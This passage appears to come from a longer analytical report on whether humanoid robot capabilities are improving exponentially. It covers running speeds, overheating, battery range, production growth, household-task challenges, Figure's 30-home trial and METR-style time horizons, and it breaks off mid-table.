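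The winner of the 400-metre obstacle race needed 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, according to Global Times' *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*. That is 1.6 metres per second, an ordinary human walking pace and less than a sixth of the flat-race winner's speed. Some of the difference is unavoidable, since obstacles slow people down too. But the policies that set running records evidently did not make humanoids fast over uneven ground, even in a race whose rules allowed remote control.

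### How robots compared with people in 2023

Better training would not have been enough without strong motors. Riener and colleagues (2023), in *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?*, compared people with 27 legged robots that existed by 2021, before the recent surge. Bigger motors are nearly always stronger, so they divided each measurement by a quantity such as mass, size or power consumption.

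The parts of the robots did well. These are some of the figures for muscles and the machines that replace them:

| | Human muscle | Electric motor | Hydraulic cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per kilogram | 50 W sustained, 100–400 W at peak | 312 W, about twice that with active cooling | 817 W |
| Efficiency | 40% | up to 96% | 53% |

The comparison leaves out batteries, pumps and other equipment that supplies the energy, so it makes the machines look better than they are. Artificial sensors also beat human ones on many measures. Pressure sensors could locate a touch to within 0.1 mm, compared with 1.8 mm for a fingertip. Robot hands can still lack a human's sense of touch, as some roboticists say, because a small patch of excellent sensor is much easier to make than a whole hand covered in sensors that survive daily use.

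Riener and colleagues found that complete robots compared less well with people than their individual parts did. The robots were less energy efficient, couldn't operate for as long, and were far less dexterous and versatile. Few had worked outside a laboratory or a staged event.

Electric motors were therefore already powerful enough, relative to their weight, for a robot to outrun a person. Much of the progress since then has come from engineers learning to use that power. Fern credits the faster half-marathon to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment" and sees no scientific advance in the running itself. If he is right, the jump from 2025 to 2026 was partly a one-time gain from making better use of what existing components could already do.

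The hardware also improved. Guo Yijie, who leads development of Tiangong Ultra, says in Beijing News' *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026) that the torque and speed of its joints rose substantially and that the power supply had to deliver much more electricity at once. Han says that Tiangong Omni was much slower a month before the Games. In that month, the team made it lighter, more powerful and better at shedding heat. Such quick changes suggest there were still easy improvements to make.

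### Overheating

Heat limits humanoids more often than the race results suggest. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to the current through it, but the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces about four times the heat. A robot holding a crouch needs a lot of torque at its knees even though nothing is moving, so its motors turn almost all their power into heat. The high efficiencies in the table apply only to motors that are turning and doing work.

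This helps explain why TWIST, the remotely controlled humanoid, overheated especially in tasks that required crouching. If it ran for too long, it shut down and collapsed.

The best before-and-after comparison is of Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids. Reyk Knuhtsen, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in July 2026 that a G1 from a year or two earlier could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before it had to cool down for 30 minutes to an hour. Understanding AI reports that, after design changes, operators now get five to 15 minutes of work for every ten minutes of rest.

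The robot could therefore work about five to nine minutes of every hour before the changes and can now work 20 to 36, roughly a fourfold improvement at the midpoints of the ranges. Most of the gain comes from shorter rests rather than longer stretches of work. Knuhtsen's numbers are informal estimates, not results from a controlled test, and the robot may have done different work in the two periods. Even at 36 minutes per hour, a customer would need almost two robots to keep one working all the time.

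Overheating may be worse on Unitree's robots than on others because the company builds them to be cheap. Lightning, which ran for 50 minutes, has a liquid cooling system adapted from Honor's smartphones. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, considers the cooling the bigger achievement of the race because motors could already manage short distances. Lightning's body was also built for running, with huge hip and knee motors, thin arms, and very light shins and feet. Lighter feet lose less energy each time they hit the ground. The same design would be a handicap for lifting boxes.

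### Battery life

The distance a robot can cover on one charge depends on its cost of transport, a standard measure of energy use that Riener and colleagues also use:

CoT = E / (mgd)

E is the energy used, m is the mass of the robot, g is the acceleration of gravity and d is the distance. If batteries make up a share f of the robot's mass and each kilogram of battery stores energy e, the range is

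d = ef / (CoT × g)

Suppose a robot has a cost of transport of 0.5, and batteries make up 15% of its mass and store 250 watt-hours per kilogram, as good lithium-ion cells do. Its range is then about 28 km. Making the whole robot bigger doesn't change the range, because the mass cancels out. Doubling the range requires cells that store twice as much energy per kilogram, batteries that make up twice the share of the mass, or half the energy use per metre. Batteries improve slowly, and carrying more of them leaves less weight for motors and payload, so most of a large gain in range would have to come from efficiency.

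Careful design could already give a robot long battery life in the 2010s. Durus, a research robot built then to walk efficiently, had up to eight hours of battery life, or five hours when walking. Riener and colleagues assume that an average person can walk for about eight hours and run for about one. Durus did much less physically than today's humanoids do, so its record doesn't mean that endurance has declined. But battery life is a poor candidate for an exponential trend, because designers trade it against strength and speed.

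### From one generation to the next

A manufacturer's specification usually gives the most a robot can do under good conditions, and measured performance over a whole task is often lower. In the test in which Lightning reportedly reached 14.5 metres per second, it covered 100 metres in 9.32 seconds, an average of 10.7 metres per second, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese robot Tiangong Ultra beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record* (2026). The same caution applies to payload and running time, because a robot that can lift a heavy box once may overheat if it has to carry boxes all day.

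The next table compares earlier and later versions of four robots.

| Robot and measure | Earlier | Later | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra, 100 m speed | 4.7 m/s (2025) | 11.6 m/s (2026) | 2.5 times | Public race |
| Unitree G1, working minutes per hour | 5–9 | 20–36 | About 4 times | Analyst's estimate |
| Figure, seconds per package | 4.05 (2025) | 2.83 (2026) | 1.4 times as fast | Company demonstrations |
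| Honor Lightning, leg length | 95 cm (April 2026) | 105 cm (August 2026) | 11% longer | Specification |

Robots improved most where the earlier version performed far below what its parts allowed. Figure's robot was already within a factor of two of human speed, so it had less room to improve. Body dimensions can hardly double or halve if the robot is supposed to fit through doors and reach ordinary shelves.

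Hands are getting more complicated. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motors or other devices that move a joint) per hand, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). A hand with more actuators does not necessarily perform tasks better, and Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers. Actuators also take up space, produce heat and can fail, which made the forearm the weakest part of Figure's robot at BMW.

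Some robots have become much cheaper. Chinese manufacturers sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics, with the cheapest at around $1,600. High Torque Robotics sells a humanoid for 39,800 yuan, or about $5,900. The robot competed at the Games in the 100 metres, the high jump and martial arts, but it is only 80 cm tall and weighs about 13 kg, so its price can't be compared with the higher price of a robot built to lift boxes.

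### How fast production is growing

The strongest case for exponential growth concerns the number of robots made. In their report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate production for five types of robot:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
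| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months |

The average doubling time across all five is about three years. This average is unweighted, so humanoids count as much as wheeled robots, even though factories made about 2,000 times as many wheeled robots.

More recent figures fit the humanoid trend. Smart Analytics Global's estimate that shipments rose 272% in the year to the first half of 2026 implies a doubling time of just over six months. Even so, Denain and Rivière call the trend anomalous. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, and that demand may not grow as demand for useful workers would. They consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable, because customers buy those for inspection and security. The humanoid trend is still some evidence, because few products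 grow this fast even early on.

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. It would run short of parts well before that. The scarcest are precision reducers, gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong rotation a joint needs. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 of them. The reference design in the report uses six planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry weight, and four cycloidal ones, common in elbows. The world makes about three million of the first kind a year and two million of the second. Both numbers give the same limit:

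3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

At the current pace, production would reach that limit in 2028. The real limit is lower, because other machines need reducers too, and it would fall further if many companies adopted hands as complex as Tesla's. But suppliers already plan to make more reducers, which don't need the clean rooms that computer chips do. New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière expect enough reducers for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030, or 5 to 15 million if robots suddenly became useful for a wide range of jobs. Production may therefore keep growing quickly for years, but it probably won't keep doubling every six months.

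Doubling production of the same humanoid doesn't make each robot more capable. Robots can also be useful when their production grows slowly, as robot arms show. They have the slowest growth of the five types, yet hundreds of thousands of them go into commercial use every year, mostly in car and electronics plants.

More production can still lead to better robots. Cheaper machines let more laboratories run experiments, and large fleets expose faults that a few prototypes would not, such as the loose cable in Agility's robots. If the robots do useful work, they can also collect data for training. But buyers who want a humanoid for a stage show don't need it to pick up a glass, so sales could keep doubling for some time without much progress in handling objects.

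## How fast is robots' handling of objects improving?

Robots can now do household jobs that no robot had publicly demonstrated in the summer of 2025, and some robots can work in homes that are new to them. Companies and outside observers have documented when these firsts happened. Success rates, speed and transfer are much harder to track over time, because the task, the robot or the scoring usually changed between results.

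### Contact, soft objects and hidden states

A small position error seldom matters while a robot arm moves through empty air, but once the arm touches something, the error produces a force. If the arm and the object together have stiffness k, an error of distance x produces a force of roughly F = kx. Suppose a gripper is 5 mm too low. On a hard table, with a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre, it presses down with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg sack. On a sponge, with a stiffness of 0.2 newtons per millimetre, it presses down with one newton.

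Such errors matter less with soft objects, but soft objects can take far more shapes. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson compares a wooden block, which lies on one of its six sides, with a towel, which can bunch up in countless ways. Imitation learning handles this variety surprisingly well. Folding a towel is otherwise easy, because it takes little force and a hand that only opens and closes, and an error of a centimetre or two doesn't matter. Holson guessed from videos in 2025 that trained robots were accurate to about 1–3 cm, which explains why there were so many videos of robots folding laundry and so few of robots using keys.

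Robots also need some information that cameras can't capture. A camera may not show whether the two layers of a plastic bag have separated, or whether a key is jammed or just needs a firmer push. The policy then receives the same observation in two situations that call for different movements. A person doing the task by hand would feel the difference, but the robot's training examples often lack this information because the person steering the robot usually can't feel what it touches.

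Cameras can give a robot some information about the force it applies. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson explains that a wrist camera can show the robot's rubber fingertips bending as they grip. When a robot spreads peanut butter, it can judge the force from the way the knife flexes and the bread squashes.

### Holson's 15 household tasks

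Holson published his challenge in September 2025, after the first World Humanoid Robot Games disappointed him. He wanted to see robots do chores, so he chose 15 tasks that he thought existing methods could not quite manage and filmed himself doing them. An entry had to be an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

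Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that it had completed most of them. Reports disagree on whether the number was 10 or 11. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) settles the matter. The company's robot also peeled an orange, but it used a tool, which the rules forbid, so the company doesn't count that task. That leaves ten. Two other teams completed one task each, so 12 of the 15 had a winner by January 2026:

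| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: nobody | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out t-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang a dress shirt: nobody |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence |
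| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: nobody |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. He now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15. His prediction of 3–10 years for the dress shirt still stands, though. He chose that range partly because a strong, dexterous hand that fits inside a sleeve is hard to build, and Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide.

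Most tasks required less than nine hours of teleoperation data. On average, the robots completed 72% of the steps and succeeded at whole tasks 52% of the time. They were usually four to ten times slower than a person, but Rivière and Denain give a wider range for similar tasks, from 2.5 times slower for making a peanut butter sandwich to about 20 times slower for folding an inside-out t-shirt.

A 52% success rate is poor for a product, but Physical Intelligence says it did not try everything that might have raised it. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary image-and-text model on the same tasks, without the robot-data pretraining its own model had received. That version never completed a task and got through only 9% of the steps. Nine hours of examples were therefore enough only because the company had already spent years collecting data on other tasks.

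A team needs only one uncut video of a success to win a medal in the challenge, and a robot that succeeds 52% of the time needs about two attempts to produce one. The table therefore shows when each task became possible rather than how reliably robots do it, and even those dates depend on which tasks teams chose to attempt. For example, nobody has claimed the silver medal for pushing open a self-closing door, although Physical Intelligence won gold for the harder task of pulling one open.

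Holson also accepts later challengers who beat the winner by 25%, so new entries can show improvement in speed. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* says the robotics company Star Motion Era unlocked a door in 49 seconds, compared with Physical Intelligence's 66, and peeled an orange by hand in 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds with the tool. It also says the company needed 120 examples for the sock, compared with Physical Intelligence's 176. These are the company's claims, and there is no sign that Holson has confirmed them, but if they are accurate, the orange task also has a winner.

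### The harder list

In January 2026, Holson set 15 new tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Several of them require speed, such as catching an egg, hammering a nail and throwing a yo-yo. A robot can take ten times as long as a person to spread peanut butter and still succeed, but an egg tossed gently from three feet away is in the air for perhaps half a second, and a large policy network runs only a few times in that period.

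Other tasks are long, fiddly or both. The robot has to fry an egg and slide it onto a plate with the yolk intact, which Holson manages two times out of three. It also has to take out the trash, open a granola bar, turn to page 67 of a paperback it is holding, and sort a poker hand without showing the cards. The robot gets 46 minutes to put a cover on a duvet because the task took Holson so long. He dropped the rule against sped-up video because companies kept breaking it.

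According to Understanding AI, nobody had announced a solution to any of the new tasks by early September 2026. Bed-making has come closest to being solved. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids tidying a bedroom and making the bed in under two minutes, and Holson allows several robots to work together. But his version of the task requires a bottom sheet, a top sheet, a comforter and decorative pillows, and Figure doesn't seem to have entered.

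Progress probably didn't halt suddenly, even though robots completed twelve tasks in about four months and then none in more than seven. Holson made the second list harder on purpose, and Physical Intelligence described its work on the first as a side project that consisted mostly of collecting data. If a company spends those weeks doing a paying customer's laundry instead, its progress won't appear on the list. Still, the lack of new completions is evidence against the idea that robots that mastered the first 15 tasks would soon manage any ordinary chore.

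### Epoch AI's grades for 14 tasks

Rivière and Denain's report, published in February 2026, covers much more than contest tasks. It grades the best available robot of any shape on 14 tasks. In the lowest stage, robots have shown only fragments of the task. In the second they have shown individual skills with severe limits, and in the third they can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions. The last two stages are pilot deployment and full commercial use. Separating the tasks that involve handling objects from those that only involve moving around shows a clear pattern:

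| Stage | Handling objects | Moving around |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | 2: cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture | 0 |
| Significant limits in the lab | 5: connecting cables in a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash | 0 |
| Validated in the lab | 3: sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | 0 |
| Pilot deployment | 0 | 2: carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
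| Production deployment | 1: picking and placing varied items | 1: manoeuvring underwater |

Robots were doing all three navigation tasks outside the laboratory, but only one of the eleven handling tasks, warehouse picking. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, puts items ranging from books to bags of Skittles into storage compartments and takes them out at close to human speed. When it can't handle an item, it calls a person and carries on with the next. Amazon also keeps people out of the arm's work area, so the scene changes only in ways the designers expected.

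Furniture assembly offers none of these advantages. To pass, a robot would have to build a piece of furniture it had never trained on, sturdy enough to use, in no more than four times the time a person needs. It couldn't skip a difficult part, because a shelf with one missing bracket may fall down. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley held planks in position while a person did all the screwing. The robot worked with one kind of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

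The grades depend on how the report defines each task. The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, but the report's cable task is to wire up a desktop PC inside its cramped case, which no robot had tried. Cooking gets the lowest grade partly because the robot must also learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations.

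These are also expert judgements made at one time, so the table doesn't show how fast robots are improving. It could become a useful record of progress if someone graded the same 14 tasks every year. Even then, five stages would be a coarse scale, and the step from a working demonstration to a pilot may be much longer than the one before it.

### Physical Intelligence's models from π0 to π0.7

Successive models from a single developer should be easier to compare, and Physical Intelligence has published more of them than most developers. According to its list of research, the company published π0 in October 2024, π0.5 in April 2025 and π\*0.6 in November 2025. It presented π0.7 in April 2026.

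π0.5 was mainly an advance in transfer. When Physical Intelligence introduced it, the company wrote that earlier demonstrations usually took place in a specific setting, often with training data from the same scene or a very similar one. π0.5 controlled a wheeled robot that tidied rooms in unfamiliar homes. Rivière and Denain report that it had trained on data from about 104 homes and did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes themselves, although it often failed on the first try.

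π\*0.6 was mainly an advance in reliability and speed. Reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts produced specialised versions for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. In February 2026 the company reported on robots at customers' sites, though the available account is second-hand. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) says that a laundry robot ran autonomously 92% of the time, which leaves about five minutes of human help in every hour, and that a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour.

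π0.7 provides the best comparison between two models. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that one π0.7 model matched the specialised π\*0.6 versions on laundry, espresso and boxes. On these three tasks, success did not noticeably improve in five months, but one model could now do the work of several. A chart of success rates would show a flat line, and a chart of how many jobs one model can do at that level would show a jump.

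The gain came mostly from how the company labelled its training data. Earlier models received a short instruction such as "fold the t-shirt" with each example. π0.7 also receives instructions for each step, a note on how fast and how good the demonstration was, and sometimes a generated picture of what the scene should look like after the next step. Engineers can therefore keep slow or failed attempts in the training data, labelled as such, and instruct the robot to work fast and well when they run it.

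The same model folded t-shirts with a pair of industrial arms 80% of the time, although it had no folding data for those arms. It had learned to fold on much smaller, hobby-grade ones, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). Physical Intelligence says experienced operators did about as well when they first tried folding with the industrial arms by remote control. That is a sensible comparison because it allows for the awkwardness of the hardware.

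Another result shows how hard it is to measure transfer. Physical Intelligence asked a robot to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, an appliance that hardly appears in the training data. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives a success rate of 5% without instructions from a person and 95% with them. The company searched its data and found two examples of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset. The Decoder looked up the public examples and saw an arm opening the drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task. The company concedes that nobody can be certain what is new to a model with so much training data.

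Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, said that with models like π0.7 robot capabilities could start to grow exponentially, as those of language models did, according to Inc. Russia. The claim has some logic, because a robot that has n skills and can perform them in any order can do up to nᵏ different tasks of k steps. Doubling the number of skills then multiplies the number of possible two-step tasks by four and possible five-step tasks by 32.

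But this is growth with the number of skills, and it becomes exponential over time only if the skills multiply at a constant rate or the robot can string together ever more of them. Also, only combinations that work count, and without guidance the air fryer task succeeded one time in 20. In April, π0.7 still couldn't make toast from a single command and needed a person to give it the steps one by one.

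In the most recent announcement, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026), Physical Intelligence lets outside developers fine-tune its latest models on their own data and claims that the newest one is more capable and learns from less data. The sock task would be a good way to check the claim about data. If a newer model reached the same success rate on the same robot with 60 examples instead of 176, it would be about three times as data-efficient, and a third model could extend the series.

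### Learning from one demonstration

If the claims that Generalist and Skild AI made in August 2026 hold up, their robots can learn a new task from one human demonstration, which in Skild's case is a video. A year earlier, by Holson's description, the usual approach was to record a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times. Going from hundreds of examples to one would be a far larger reduction than the threefold to fivefold one that the Toyota study measured. It would also matter commercially, because a hotel or a small factory could show a robot a new job in the morning and have it working by lunchtime. With that ability, a robot that cooks could also try the recipe-learning part of Epoch AI's cooking task.

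The demonstration lacks a success rate that outsiders can compare. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes Generalist's previous model, which the company says reached that figure after training for the tasks. A robot that has seen only one example will presumably do worse. If it succeeds 95% of the time, collecting hundreds of examples no longer makes much sense for many jobs, but if it succeeds 30% of the time, the demonstration is an impressive start and the customer still has to collect data.

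"New" can also mean several things, as the air fryer showed. A task may count as new because nobody trained the robot on that particular phone and box, even though it has put a thousand other objects into containers. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding AI that coping with a different background is basically solved, at least for his company, but that other kinds of transfer remain difficult. His example was a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and then gets one with buckles.

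Learning from one demonstration might get round that problem without solving it. If showing the robot the buckles once is enough, it matters less that the robot couldn't work them out for itself. This would suit a workplace, where somebody is around to give the demonstration. It would help less in a home, where an owner who bought the robot to save time might have to demonstrate how to handle hundreds of different objects.

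### Figure's trial in 30 homes

The largest published test of a humanoid in unfamiliar homes dates from 17 September 2026. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, using a new model called Helix 2.5. The company had trained the robots for these three chores in other places, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to them, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The trial therefore tested whether the robots could do familiar chores in new places with new objects, and it included no new tasks.

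Figure set the rules before it began. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) lists them:

- In the living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most one minute per toy.
- It had three minutes to fold each towel, and the four corners had to end up within about an inch of one another.
- On the bed, the pillows and both upper corners of the duvet had to reach the top third, with the fabric smooth. The robot had one minute per pillow and per side.
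- A partly finished job counted as a failure, and so did any attempt in which a person stepped in for safety.
- The company used one fixed version of the model for each chore in all 30 homes.

Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because a low sofa or a dark bedroom affects every attempt in the same home.

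Figure also tested a second model that had the same design and the same training for the three chores but had not first trained on Index. Index is Figure's collection of videos that people record with phones and wearable cameras as they go about everyday activities. The second model succeeded 9% of the time according to most reports, and 8.3% according to Levi's. Evaluators did not know which model they were scoring, and both models started from the same arrangements of objects.

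The 9% and 56% scores come from two models dating from the same month, so the difference between them does not measure progress over time. The weaker model is an experimental control that Figure would never have sold. Figure's earlier model, Helix 02, would have been the right comparison for progress, but it relied on training data from the places where it worked, and it has no published score in these homes. Helix 02 also started from a model already trained on images and text, while the control was trained from scratch. The stronger model's advantage over a realistic alternative is therefore probably smaller than sixfold.

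Whole-task scoring also makes the difference look larger. Suppose tidying the living room had the average success rate and the robot handled each of 14 toys independently. It would have to succeed with about 96% of the toys to finish the task 56% of the time (0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56), and with about 84% to finish 9% of the time. Under that assumption, pretraining cut the failure rate per toy from about 16% to 4%, which is a very good result but not well described as "six times better". The score could also rise quickly from here, since 99% success per toy would bring the whole task to 87%.

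The rules are stricter than in most company tests, but Figure reported the results itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently reviewed them. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, posted what he described as four hours of the robot's work in the homes (Adcock, 2026). Fitting 420 attempts into four hours would leave 34 seconds for each, too little to pick up 13 toys, so the video must omit or speed up many of the attempts. A household robot that fails at 44% of its chores would not save its owner much time. Figure says that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News.

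### Is there a series to fit a curve to?

These are the closest matches between earlier and later results on physical robots:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Specialised π\*0.6 models, November 2025 | One π0.7 model does equally well, April 2026 | Yes, on three tasks, but only in the company's own tests |
| Speed | Physical Intelligence unlocks a door in 66 seconds | Star Motion Era does it in 49 | Partly: different robots, and the second time is unconfirmed |
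| Breadth | 12 of Holson's first 15 tasks in about four months | None of the next 15 in over seven months | No, the second list is harder |
| Transfer | π0.5 tidies unfamiliar homes, April 2025 | Helix 2.5 completes 56% of chores in unfamiliar homes, September 2026 | No, the chores and scoring differ |

Outside simulation, only success rates have two properly comparable results, and these show no change. The next-best evidence is for speed, which rose by about a third on a single task. Robots appear to have improved most in breadth and transfer, but neither has two comparable results. In the simulated BEHAVIOR contest, which does have two, the best score more than doubled in a year. None of these measures has a third comparable result, so none can distinguish exponential from steady growth.

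Figure's trial would be worth repeating for this reason. Suppose the same test gives success rates of 56% in 2026 and 76% in 2027. The rate would reach 96% in 2028 if it kept rising by 20 points a year, or 89% if the odds of success kept growing by the same factor. With 420 attempts a year, however, chance variation in the first two results would make the straight-line forecast uncertain by about nine points either way, which is more than the seven-point gap between the forecasts. Figure would need about 1,600 attempts a year to have a good chance of telling the two kinds of growth apart by 2028, or else several more years of results.

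## Can robots be measured by the length of task they complete?

Holson's lists, Epoch AI's grades and Figure's trial have no common unit, so their results can't form a single trend. METR, a research organisation that tracks language models, avoids this problem by measuring each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. This puts different kinds of tasks on one scale, and evaluators can add harder ones without starting the record again. With a robot version, we might learn that the best household robot completes half of the jobs that take a person four minutes. That would be useful only if jobs that take people longer are also harder for robots.

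### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure for a set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR first pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to do the tasks. They work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If three people need 10, 20 and 90 minutes, the ordinary mean is 40 minutes and the geometric mean is 26.

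The AI system then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check any run that may have cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

logit(p) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)). The fit estimates the time horizon h and the slope β. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%. The slope measures how strongly task length affects success. It averages roughly 0.6 in METR's software tests, and at that value each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

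The horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not the machine. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This difference would matter to a robot's owner, who could plan around a robot that always folds towels and never folds shirts, but not around one that fails half the time at both.

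Suppose a robot has a one-hour horizon and β is 0.6. Rearranging the formula gives the length of task that the robot completes with any other probability:

t = h × 2^(−logit(p)/β)

For an 80% success rate, logit(p) is ln 4, or about 1.39, so a robot with a one-hour horizon needs a task that is 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes long. For 99%, the task must be 7.7 doublings shorter, or about 18 seconds long. Physical work often needs the higher reliability. Figure's target at BMW was correct placement in more than 99% of its 84-second cycles. If a person also needed 84 seconds for that job, a robot with a one-hour horizon would be expected to succeed about 96% of the time.

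METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80%, but not for 99%, because measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If two tasks in a hundred are faulty and impossible to complete, even a perfect system scores 98%. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, since the trends for 50% and 80% are very similar. The formula supports this as long as β stays the same. If systems learn to do longer tasks but still make occasional mistakes on short ones, β falls and the 99% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon.

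### The latest trend for language models

METR's original results, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR published its latest results in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The update added far longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, where the models did worse. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

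METR needed the longer tasks because the best models were solving some of the hardest ones it had. Its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A robot test would have the same problem if the best robots could do most of its longest tasks.

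The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the trend would stay the same. The trend would change if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the reanalysis could not test.

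Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. With β at 0.6, these figures imply that the 50% horizon rose from about 40 minutes to two and a half hours, a doubling time of just under four months.

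Results are less impressive at 80% reliability. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay that compares benchmarks with data from inside AI companies, models reach 80% only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, once the results are adjusted for faulty tasks and tools. Horizons projected from benchmarks would be 41 and 33 times as long. The essay also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. The periods and methods differ, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with METR's assumption that horizons at all levels of reliability grow similarly.

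### METR's first attempt to include robots

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to existing tests in other fields. Horizons for science questions, mathematics and programming ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. In one of the computer tests, more than 75% of sampled failures involved clicks in the wrong place. This is similar to a robot closing its gripper a centimetre to the left of a cup, so the computer results are some evidence that a system with poor precision can still improve quickly.

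The only robot arm in the study was simulated. METR used 18 tasks from RLBench, a benchmark for robot manipulation, and treated the length of each task's demonstrations as the time a human would take. This is a poor substitute because the demonstrations show the simulated arm doing the task, so their length depends on how fast the arm moves. A person might do the same task by hand in a fraction of the time.

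METR also had only each policy's overall score, without its results on individual tasks. An overall score can't determine both h and β, so METR assumed that β was 0.6, as in its software tests, and searched for the horizon that would produce the score. This invented example shows what can go wrong:

| Human time | Robot A's success rate | Robot B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 92% | 55% |
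| 1 minute | 77% | 48% |
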